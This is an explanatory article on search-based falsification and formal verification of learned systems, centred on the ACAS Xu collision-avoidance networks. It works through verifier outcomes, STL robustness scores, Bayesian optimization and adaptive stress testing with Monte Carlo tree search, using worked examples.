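# Search-based falsification and formal verification of learned systems

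## Learned systems, requirements and two ways to look for failures

Falsification and formal verification are the two main ways of finding out whether a learned system can fail. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most are neural networks, which turn numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Falsification searches for an input that makes the system fail by running it on chosen inputs. Formal verification tries to prove, usually by computer, that no input of a given kind can make the system fail. Engineers apply both to aircraft, cars and robots, and more recently to language models.

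### A network that advises aircraft

Researchers have tested both approaches on a small family of neural networks since 2017. The networks come from work on ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Such a system tracks nearby traffic and recommends a manoeuvre in the last minute before a possible collision. The designers of ACAS Xu computed a score for every manoeuvre in every situation on a fine grid and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that, even after thinning by a factor of 180, the table had 120 million grid points and took up over 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers cannot hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive, so they trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table.

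The network takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. To save computing time, Julian and colleagues then replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of the last two inputs, so each takes only the other five. The networks remained research. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ACAS X logic that regulators accepted is still a numeric table.

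The networks imitated the table well. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The probability of one was slightly lower with the final networks (1.451 × 10⁻⁴) than with the table (1.472 × 10⁻⁴). They still wrote that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state. They were right, but explaining why requires some definitions.

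### The two questions

The *system under test* is the learned system being examined, together with whatever it controls if the requirement concerns both. For example, the requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing concerns only the network. But whether two aircraft have a near mid-air collision also depends on how the aircraft turns, what the network advises a second later and what the intruder does meanwhile, so a requirement that rules out such collisions needs a system under test that includes the aircraft as well as the network. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that requirements on the network alone do not prove the aircraft safe. They found collisions even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

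A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that the search may choose. Examples from the Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field include sensor noise, the behaviour of other vehicles and the weather. A *specification* is a precise statement of the allowed inputs and of what must be true for each of them. A *counterexample* is an allowed input, or sequence of inputs, that violates the specification.

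Write X for the set of allowed inputs, f(x) for what the system does on input x, and U for the unsafe set, meaning every outcome that the specification forbids. The two questions are then:

- Falsification: find some x ∈ X with f(x) ∈ U.
- Verification: show that f(x) ∉ U for every x ∈ X.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the verification question positively, as "x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y", where Y is the set of permitted outputs and U is everything outside it. For the intruder straight ahead, x is a list of five numbers, X allows a range for each, and U contains every output that ranks "clear of conflict" best. The same form covers *local robustness*, the requirement that a classifier give the same answer for all inputs within a distance ε of a given input x₀. X is then the set of those inputs, and U contains every output in which another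 class scores at least as high as the original one.

For near mid-air collisions, x is the sequence of disturbances at every time step, and f represents a run of the simulator. A sequence of 50 steps with three disturbances at each step is a point in a 150-dimensional space, and this high dimension is a large part of why such searches are hard.

Exactly one of the two tasks can succeed on any given problem. What differs is the evidence each of them needs. One x with f(x) ∈ U settles the matter, because anyone with the system can run it on that x and look. Passed tests never add up to a proof when X is continuous, and a small construction shows why. Suppose a network with one input has passed a million tests. Pick an untested point c, and a distance δ so small that no test lies within δ of it. Now take

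h(x) = k · [max(0, x − c + δ) − 2 max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − δ)].

This function is zero everywhere except within δ of c, where it has a spike of height kδ. It consists of three ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with zero and that the ACAS Xu networks use throughout. Adding h to the network's output gives another network that passes the same million tests but, for a suitable k, fails at c. Both networks produce identical test results, so the results cannot show which one was tested. Judging how much confidence a million passed tests justify takes statistics, and assumptions about how the tester chose the tests.

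There are ways around this, but each changes the problem. If X is finite, running every input is a proof. Computer inputs are always finite in number, but five inputs of 32 bits each allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations (about 10⁴⁸), too many to run. Bak and Tran round the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the network, so the rounded system can be checked by brute force in places where the original cannot. Another way is to prove a limit on how fast the output can change between tested points, which requires knowledge of the network's internals.

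A single counterexample can refute a claim that something bad never happens, but not a claim that something good eventually happens, since the good thing may still happen after any finite run ends. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the first kind of claim a "safety" property and the second a "liveness" property. In practice, adding a deadline removes the difficulty, because a recorded run can violate a requirement such as "the vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds". Engineers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) works out, in general, which requirements a tester can refute from outside the system.

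### Holds, violated, unknown

A verifier reports that a specification *holds*, that it is *violated*, or that the answer is *unknown*. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports all three results for the collision-avoidance networks. The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder straight ahead. It found an input on which one network violated a rule about when to stop or continue a weak left turn, and it ran out of time checking the rule that a network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

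A *sound* verifier never returns "holds" when the specification does not hold. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, settles every case in its class as "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier with a four-hour limit may still return "unknown".

Incompleteness mostly comes from approximation. To save computation, a verifier may compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on X and probably some that it cannot. If this set does not intersect U, the specification holds. If it does, the intersection may contain only outputs the network cannot produce on X, so the specification may still hold. Liu and colleagues allow an incomplete solver to return "violated" in this case. In this report, "violated" requires an actual counterexample, and without one the result is "unknown".

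The field's annual competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. The organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that returned "violated" has to produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool therefore loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

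Even that check needs care, because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints to within a small tolerance. This slightly enlarged the problem, so one tool could prove a specification and another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the specification only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival that returned "holds". Rounding can also invalidate proofs. Guy Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and said that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the solvers inside some verifiers may include heuristics that break soundness.

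In the same scheme, a falsifier can return "violated" or "unknown", but never "holds". A search that uses up its budget without finding a counterexample returns "unknown", however long it ran. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that falsification gives no guarantee of correctness when it finds no counterexample. Corso and colleagues use looser language, describing a system as "deemed safe" when adequate exploration has found no failure. That is a decision somebody makes under uncertainty rather than a verdict. Their group's overview for the Stanford AI Lab lists how sure one may be in that situation as an open question.

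### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the rate of failure

The survey by Corso and colleagues distinguishes three tasks that people call testing a system for failures. Two of them require a disturbance model p(x), which gives the likelihood of each sequence of disturbances in the real environment. Experts can specify this model themselves or fit it to data.

| Task | What it computes | Needs p(x)? |
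|---|---|---|
| Falsification | any x with f(x) ∈ U | no |
| Most-likely failure analysis | the x with the largest p(x) among those with f(x) ∈ U | yes |
| Failure probability estimation | the probability that f(x) ∈ U when x follows p | yes |

The simulations of the collision-avoidance networks show why the distinction matters. If all 10 million encounters counted equally, a probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ means about 1,450 near mid-air collisions, so simulation alone was enough to show that failures exist. Some of these failures would have happened with any adviser. Sydney Katz and colleagues describe states in which neither climbing nor descending can avoid the collision. A search that places no limits on the intruder's behavior will also report that the intruder can ram the other aircraft.

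Lee, Silbermann and colleagues (2018) argue that engineers cannot eliminate every failure in a random and complex environment, so they need to know which failures are most likely. In the simplest case, where the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest sum of squared disturbances. An engineer can learn more from a collision that takes the least disturbance to cause than from a ramming.

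Finding the most likely failure does not give the rate of failure. A thousand different failures, each somewhat less likely than that one, can together add far more to the rate. Estimating the rate also takes many simulations when failures are rare. Sydney Katz and colleagues note that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes billions of plain simulations. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the excess.

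The most likely failure and the failure rate both depend on the accuracy of the disturbance model p. If p gives too little probability to sharp turns by intruders, collisions caused by those turns will look rarer than they are. Falsification and verification need only the set X, and a correct proof means the probability of failure is zero under every disturbance model that stays inside X. But someone has to choose the boundary of X, and the proof doesn't cover an input even slightly outside it.

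### Access to the system

A *black-box* method runs the system and observes its outputs. A *white-box* method uses knowledge of the system's internals, such as a neural network's weights. Gray-box access lies between them. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its internals are known but too complex to reason about, so a network with billions of parameters may be a black box even to the company that trained it. The Stanford AI Lab describes a study of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the search could not see the simulator's state and could control the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator. Such limited access suits an organisation that wants outsiders to test its product without learning how it works.

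Proofs generally require white-box access because, as the spike construction above shows, outside observation of a continuous system cannot exclude a failure. Searches for failures can be black-box or white-box. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, typically begins with a white-box search for a counterexample, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes. It uses the network's gradients, which show how each input number affects the output, to move step by step towards a violation while staying inside X. If that fails, it tries a quick proof by *bound propagation*, which computes limits on the network's values layer by layer. If that also fails, it uses *branch and bound*, which splits X into smaller pieces and treats each separately, with further searches for counterexamples along the way.

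### Two traditions

The search methods came from control engineering and aviation. Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require collision avoidance systems on large aircraft. From the 1980s, engineers tested these systems in simulation, using statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other. For ACAS X, they fitted the models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. They also stress-tested by hand, varying climb rates and miss distances to produce the worst situations they could think of. Collision avoidance was one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing, which automates this work with a learning algorithm.

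Verification comes from computer science and has two roots, model checking and constraint solving. Model checking explores every possible execution of a discrete model of a program and either confirms the specification or returns an execution that violates it. In constraint solving, the verifier writes the network and the negation of the specification as one system of equations and inequalities, then uses a solver to look for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists proves the specification. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs.

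Researchers from both traditions studied the collision-avoidance networks, partly because some people worked in both. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer helped write the compression paper, which used millions of simulated encounters, and also *Reluplex*, which argued that simulated encounters were insufficient. Kochenderfer has since written *Algorithms for Validation* with Katz and colleagues, a textbook that teaches falsification, failure probabilities and formal methods within one framework.

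## Black-box search guided by a failure score

Black-box testing with random inputs takes too many runs when failures are rare. Guided search scores each run by how close it came to a failure and uses the scores so far to choose the next input.

Much of the research uses the same example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the models in the field's yearly falsification competition. Its inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and its outputs are the speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. The car has no learned components, but the search uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way on a neural network. The competition also includes a neural controller that positions a levitating magnet.

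### From a requirement to a score

Take the requirement "speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds". In Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a temporal logic for numerical signals, it reads

□[0,20] (v < 120),

where v is the speed and □ means "always". The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and the brackets give the time window in seconds. Formulas can also contain "not", "and" and "or".

Each formula has a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the usual rules:

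| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| v < c | c − v |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | the minimum of ρ(A) over the time window |
| eventually A | the maximum of ρ(A) over the time window |

"Always" takes a minimum because it is a long "and", with one part for each moment. "Eventually" is a long "or". Here is a short made-up run:

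| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed v | 0 | 58 | 94 | 112 | 107 |
| 120 − v | 120 | 62 | 26 | 8 | 13 |

The score for the speed limit is 8, the smallest number in the bottom row. The score for "the car eventually exceeds 100" is 12, the largest value of v − 100. The score for both requirements together is 8. If the car had reached 123 at 15 seconds, the score for the speed limit would have been −3, and the run would be a counterexample.

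"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of the scores for "not A" and B. One of the competition's requirements is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. If the engine peaks at 2,900 rpm and the early speed peaks at 37, the two scores are −100 and −2, so the run scores −2, which is a violation. To find such a run, a search has to push the early speed above 35 while keeping the engine below 3,000 rpm.

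The score for the speed limit depends only on the worst moment. A car that reaches 112 for an instant gets the same score as one that drives at 112 for 15 seconds. The score also depends on how often the speed is sampled. The five samples above would miss a peak at 17 seconds, which is why the competition samples the car every 0.01 seconds. Papers differ on whether a score of exactly zero counts as a violation.

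### From a signal to a list of numbers

The throttle can change at any moment, so a throttle signal involves infinitely many choices, more than any search can handle. Nenzi's lecture course *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes the usual solution. The tester picks a few moments, called control points, and the search chooses only the signal's value at each one. A fixed rule fills in the rest, for example by holding each value until the next control point or connecting the values with straight lines or smooth curves. With a new value every 5 seconds for 30 seconds, each pedal needs 6 numbers, so the two pedals together give an input vector of 12. The vector can also include starting conditions. In the competition's F-16 fighter jet model, it consists only of the jet's initial roll, pitch and yaw.

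This choice excludes most signals from the search. For example, a one-second press of the throttle starting at second 7 does not fit the 5-second format. If the car fails only on excluded signals, the search will never find the failure, however long it runs.

Using more control points excludes fewer input signals. Nenzi points out that piecewise linear signals can come as close as one likes to any continuous signal, so if a continuous counterexample exists, some finite number of control points is enough to find one, provided that small changes in the input change the score only a little. But nobody knows that number in advance, and every extra control point adds a dimension to the search. The search can also choose the times of the control points, which doubles the length of the vector, or start with few points and add more.

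The signal format can matter more than the search method. One requirement in the competition is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Khandait and colleagues report that purely random sampling found a violation in one of ten trials when teams could choose the signal format, and in all ten when the rules required signals with steps at least 5 seconds apart.

### Choosing the next input

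The search itself is a loop:

1. Choose a vector of control points and build the input signals from it.
2. Simulate the system.
3. Compute the score of the run.
4. If the score is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, go back to step 1, unless the budget has run out.

The methods differ in how they choose the next vector. *Simulated annealing* changes the current vector at random and simulates the result. If the score falls, the search continues from the new vector. If the score rises by Δ, the search accepts the new vector with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks over time. A vector with a score 4 higher has a 61% chance of acceptance at T = 8 but only a 2% chance at T = 1. Accepting worse vectors early on lets the search leave a local minimum that contains no failure.

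*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of vectors from a normal distribution, simulates them all and ranks them by score. Then it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to lower scores. It uses only the ranking, so the size of the differences between scores has no effect.

A language model can also choose which inputs to try next. GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the input ranges and the scores so far, and GPT-5 suggests up to eight input vectors. GLLMPro discards duplicates and illegal inputs, then simulates the rest.

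### Bayesian optimization

A single simulation can take minutes or hours, according to *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, 2021). When simulations are this slow, it is worth spending more computation on choosing each input. Bayesian optimization does this by fitting a surrogate model to the scores so far and using it to choose the next input.

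The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. For every untried input, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Both follow from an assumption about how similar the scores of two inputs are likely to be, in the form of a covariance function such as

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

Here s is the typical spread of the scores, and ℓ is the distance over which scores stay related. Let y be the list of scores so far and m the average score expected beforehand. K is the matrix of covariances between the past runs, and k(x) the list of covariances between a new input x and each past run. Then the predicted score and its variance are

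μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

Close to a past run, the prediction approaches that run's score and the variance shrinks to zero. Far from all past runs, the prediction returns to m and the variance to s².

An *acquisition function* combines the two numbers into a single measure of how useful a run at x would be. Mathesen and colleagues use *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which the new run would lower the best score so far, y*, if a run that fails to lower it counts as zero:

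EI(x) = (y* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (y* − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density.

Here is one step with invented numbers. To keep the input to a single number, suppose the driver holds the throttle at x for 20 seconds and never brakes. At x = 40 the car reached 80, for a score of 40, and at x = 80 it reached 110, for a score of 10. Take m = 25, s = 20 and ℓ = 20. The two runs are 40 apart, so their covariance is 400 × e⁻² ≈ 54, and K⁻¹(y − m) works out to (0.0434, −0.0434). Full throttle has a covariance of 4.4 with the run at 40 and 242.6 with the run at 80. Its predicted score is therefore 25 + 4.4 × 0.0434 − 242.6 × 0.0434 ≈ 14.7. The same calculation for two other settings gives:

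| Throttle x | Predicted score μ | Standard deviation σ | Expected improvement | Chance of a negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25.0 | 11.9 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 90 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 100 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 18% |

A throttle of 90 has the lowest predicted score, but it is so close to the run at 80 that simulating it would add little information. The score at full throttle is more uncertain and has the highest expected improvement, so the search simulates full throttle next. If the car reaches 121, the score is −1 and the search ends. If it reaches only 118, the search adds the new run to the other two and repeats the calculation.

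The probability in the last column is also an acquisition function. Falsification requires a negative score, not just a better one. *An active learning approach to the falsification of black box cyber-physical systems*, the 2017 paper behind Nenzi's lecture, uses this probability to choose new inputs. Both criteria select full throttle in the example, but they can lead to different choices.

The time needed for the matrix calculation grows with the cube of the number of runs. This hardly matters for a few hundred runs of a slow simulator, but if the simulator finishes in milliseconds, it may be quicker to run more inputs instead.

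High dimensions are a bigger problem. In a space of 40 numbers, a few hundred runs leave almost all of it unexplored. Uncertainty is greatest at the edges, so standard Bayesian optimization spends most of its runs there, which helps if failures involve extreme inputs, as they often do, but otherwise wastes those runs. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) saw both effects in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*. They tested four requirements on the same car, each with 40 input numbers and a limit of 1,000 simulations per trial. Standard Bayesian optimization violated one engine-speed requirement after 13 simulations on average, but found no violations of the other three in 20 trials each.

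Ramezani and colleagues then tried TuRBO, a variant that fits the Gaussian process only inside a box around the best input so far. The box doubles in size after repeated successes and halves after repeated failures. TuRBO found violations of those three requirements in nearly every trial. On the eleven hardest problems, its best version succeeded in 80% of trials on average, compared with 16% for the standard method. On problems with failures in the corners, TuRBO was often slower than the standard method.

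The Gaussian process above also assumes that the score changes smoothly, but a small change in throttle can trigger an extra gear shift and make the score jump. The surrogate then fits a smooth curve across the jump and is wrong on both sides of it. A small box is less likely to contain a jump, which is another reason to use TuRBO.

### Searching a cheap copy of the system

Bayesian optimization discards most of the data a simulation produces. A 33-second drive sampled every 0.01 seconds gives about 3,300 speeds, but Bayesian optimization fits its surrogate to only one score from that run. Other tools use the full recording to build a surrogate of the system itself, then search that surrogate.

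ARIsTEO searches for failures in models that take hours to simulate. In the competition, it runs the real model once and fits a formula that predicts the next output from a few recent outputs and inputs. It searches the formula for a counterexample, then tests that counterexample on the real model. If the real model also fails, the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample was *spurious*, and ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its data, refits the formula and tries again. At one hour per simulation, 1,500 runs of the real model would take about two months, while the same number of runs of the formula takes very little time.

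Because of the check on the real system, a bad surrogate cannot cause a false alarm. It can still cause a miss if it predicts that the dangerous inputs are safe and the search never tests any of them on the real system. Kötz and colleagues note that the approach works only while the surrogate stays close to the system.

FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree, which predicts the score through a series of yes-or-no questions about the control points. A path through the tree might be "throttle above 80 in the first 5 seconds, brake below 20 after that, predicted score −4". FlexiFal looks for a path with a negative predicted score or, if there is none, the path whose prediction is closest to zero. It then simulates inputs that meet the conditions on that path. If none of them violates the requirement, it collects more data and trains a new tree. The conditions also give engineers a rough explanation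 of the failure, which a Gaussian process does not. Another version of FlexiFal uses a neural network as the surrogate. According to Kötz and colleagues, it searches that network for likely failures using adversarial attacks and neural network verifiers.

FReaK, by Stanley Bak and colleagues, relies on an idea from the mathematician Bernard Koopman: a nonlinear system can become linear if one tracks additional quantities. Take the system

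xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ, yₜ₊₁ = b yₜ + c xₜ².

The system xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ, yₜ₊₁ = b yₜ + c xₜ² is nonlinear because of the square. But if z stands for x², then zₜ₊₁ = a² zₜ and yₜ₊₁ = b yₜ + c zₜ, and all three equations are linear. FReaK fits a linear model of this kind to recorded runs. Because the model is linear, FReaK can compute its *reachable set*, which is all the states the model can reach from any allowed input, without simulating inputs one at a time. A solver then finds the input with the lowest score under the model, and FReaK runs that input on the real system.

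Reachable sets are a tool of formal verification, but here a set with no violation proves only that the linear model meets the specification, not that the real system does. The linear model is usually inexact because, as Kötz and colleagues point out, no finite list of extra quantities is enough for most nonlinear systems. Their tool instead trains a neural network to predict how fast each quantity changes. Engineers can build in the equations they already know, so the network has to learn only the rest.

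### Where the score misleads

All these methods assume that lower scores lead towards failures, but sometimes the score gives no direction. Ramezani and colleagues tested a requirement that forbids a sequence of gears: first, second, third and then second again, each within a set time window. A gear is either right or wrong, so every run that misses any part of the sequence gets the same score, even if it was wrong for only a moment. The best version of TuRBO produced the forbidden sequence in 45% of trials. A method that ignores the score and alternates between random and extreme inputs did so in 30%.

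One answer is to write a better score by hand. The developers of ATheNA, another competition tool, studied how each model works and wrote an extra score for every requirement. For the rule about staying in first gear, the handwritten score rewards throttle values close to 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three control points. The developers used only this score and gave the automatic one no weight. This approach can work well, but it requires an engineer who can look inside the model.

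The score can also mislead the search. Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, describes a small artificial system with two starting coordinates, each between −1 and 1. From one large region, the system passes close to a forbidden zone but never enters it. The failures start in a square that covers 1/400 of the space, where the system follows different equations. A search guided by the score is drawn to the near misses. With 300 simulations per trial, it found a failure in 11 of 50 trials, while random sampling found one in 17 of 50. Khandait then changed the local part of the search to head for the square, which raised the number to 39 of 50 but again required knowledge of the system's internals.

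A more common difficulty is the *scale problem*, which arises when a formula combines signals in different units. Suppose the car must stay below 120 in speed and below 4,750 rpm in engine speed, and compare two runs:

| | Top speed | Top rpm | Speed margin | Rpm margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 100 | 4,000 | 20 | 750 | 20 |
| Run B | 99 | 4,700 | 21 | 50 | 21 |

Run B is within about 1% of over-revving the engine. Run A is not close to breaking either limit, but it has the lower score, so the search continues from Run A. The rpm margin affects the score only when it is smaller than the speed margin. With "or", which takes the maximum, the signal with the large numbers masks the other one.

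*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) isolates the effect of units on a tool's success. It multiplies one of a model's outputs, and the limits on that output in the requirement, by the same factor, between 0.01 and 1,000. The same inputs violate the requirement before and after, so any change in the tool's success comes only from the units.

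Dividing each signal by its range can correct for differences in scale, but Corso and colleagues note that the range may not be known in advance. Mathesen and colleagues add that masking can happen even between signals on the same scale. Their method, minBO, applies to requirements joined by "and". It fits a separate Gaussian process to each requirement's score, whereas a standard search fits one to the minimum of all the scores. This requires no extra simulations, because each run provides every score. minBO then picks the input with the largest expected improvement for any of the requirements.

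Mathesen and colleagues tested this on the F-16 model, which combines altitude with roll and pitch limits that have very small values. With 300 simulations per trial, minBO found a violation in all 50 trials and standard Bayesian optimization in 38. On the car model, where the three requirements have similar scales, the two methods performed about equally well (48 and 49 out of 50).

ConBO-LS extends the idea to long lists of requirements. It joins all the requirements on a model with "and", searches for a violation of any of them, and removes each one from the list once it has found a counterexample. In the competition it can run 1,500 simulations in total for all the requirements on a model, whereas other tools may run 1,500 for each. To save computation, it concentrates on the requirements that look most likely to fail. Khandait's thesis describes how LS-emiBO, which appears to be an earlier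 version, does this. A classifier learns which requirement tends to have the lowest score for which inputs, and the search fits Gaussian processes only for the most promising requirements. It then maximises a weighted sum of their expected improvements, where each weight is the estimated probability that the requirement has the lowest score at that input. With only one requirement, ConBO-LS is ordinary Bayesian optimization. The same software package contains Part-X, which estimates how much of the input space leads to failure.

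ForeSee handles "or" as well as "and", and never compares scores in different units. It treats the formula as a tree, with the whole requirement at the top and simple comparisons such as "rpm < 4,750" at the bottom. At each branch, it selects one part to follow, computes a numerical score for that part alone, and checks only whether the other parts are true or false.

For the two limits above, ForeSee can use CMA-ES to lower the speed margin in some simulations and the rpm margin in others. Run B would then count as good progress on rpm, whatever its speed. Some paths through the formula help more than others, but which ones is not known in advance. ForeSee therefore selects paths with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries every branch a little and returns more often to those that have worked well.

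## Monte Carlo tree search and adaptive stress testing

Bayesian optimization and the other guided searches described so far choose the whole input before the run starts and get one score at the end. This wastes information when a failure depends on a sequence of disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated encounter in which a collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb. The pilot takes five seconds to respond, and in that time the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the climb begins from below the other aircraft. The system later reverses its advice, but the pilot again responds late, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision 36 seconds into the encounter.

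This collision requires several vertical movements at the right moments while the aircraft turn towards each other. Even with only ten possible manoeuvres per second, there are 10³⁶ possible sequences over 36 seconds. But many of these share a beginning, so if the first 20 seconds bring the aircraft into a dangerous position, a search can keep those 20 seconds and vary only the remaining 16. Adaptive stress testing (AST) reuses promising beginnings in this way, and it looks for the most likely failure rather than any failure.

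### The searcher plays the environment

AST treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. The process has states, actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the next state, which depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). In AST the decision-maker is an opponent that controls the environment, whereas in most applications it would be the car or the aircraft system. At each step t the opponent chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust or another pilot's turn, and the simulator, which contains the system under test, computes the next state. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns by trial and error which disturbances earn the most reward.

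The simulator must reset, advance by one step and report when a run is over. After each step it also reports how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure occurred.

If the simulator's state is hidden, as it was for Lee and colleagues, the search chooses only a random seed at each step, and the simulator uses that seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model p. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can use the list of seeds so far in place of the state, and it can return to any earlier step by replaying the seeds up to that step.

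### The reward

The reward has three parts:

- each ordinary step earns log p(xₜ | sₜ), the log-likelihood of the disturbance in the current state sₜ;
- a run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus R, which may be zero;
- a run that ends without a failure loses d points, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from a failure.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total for a failing run is

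R + Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) = R + log Π p(xₜ | sₜ).

The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances. R is the same for every failing run, and the logarithm increases with its argument, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most likely one. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is in fact concave, but the argument only needs it to be increasing.)

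In an invented example, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. At each of three steps, the search chooses a push x towards the car, measured in standard deviations. If x follows a standard normal distribution, log p(x) = −0.92 − x²/2. The bonus R is zero.

| Run | Pushes | Log-likelihood | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0, 0, 3 | −7.26 | collision | −7.26 |
| Drift | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −6.13 | collision | −6.13 |
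| Straight | 0, 0, 0 | −2.76 | misses by 20 metres | −22.76 |

The drift ranks above the lunge because its three moderate pushes, though larger in total, are about 3.1 times as likely as one extreme push and two steps with no push.

The units of the miss distance affect which run scores highest. If the simulator measured it in tens of metres, the straight run would lose only 2 points, and its total of −4.76 would be higher than those of both collisions. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) prevent this in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* by subtracting a large constant from the total of every run that ends without a failure. The miss distance then becomes optional, but it still helps early in the search, when no run has failed and nothing else distinguishes the runs that came close.

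### One iteration of the tree search

Lee and colleagues maximise this reward with Monte Carlo tree search. The branches of their tree are disturbances, whereas ForeSee uses the same algorithm to choose between parts of a formula. The root is the start of the run, and every other node is a moment the search reached through a particular sequence of disturbances. Each iteration simulates one run and has four steps.

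1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, the search moves down the tree. At each node s it picks the disturbance x with the highest value of

   Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q(s, x) is the average reward that past runs collected from this disturbance onwards. N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried x there.
2. *Expansion.* When the run reaches a moment that is not yet in the tree, the search adds a node for it.
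3. *Rollout.* From the new node, the simulator continues to the end of the run with random disturbances drawn from p.
4. *Backup.* The search goes back up the path and updates the average reward of every disturbance it selected.

The second term in the formula is a bonus for disturbances that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times. A left turn averages −30 over 15 tries, and a right turn averages −34 over 5. With c = 10, the values are −25.5 for left and −26.3 for right, so the search picks the left turn. With c = 100, the setting Lee and colleagues used, they are 14.7 and 43.4, so it picks the right turn. If that run ends in a collision and collects −4 from the turn onwards, the average for the right turn rises from −34 to −29.

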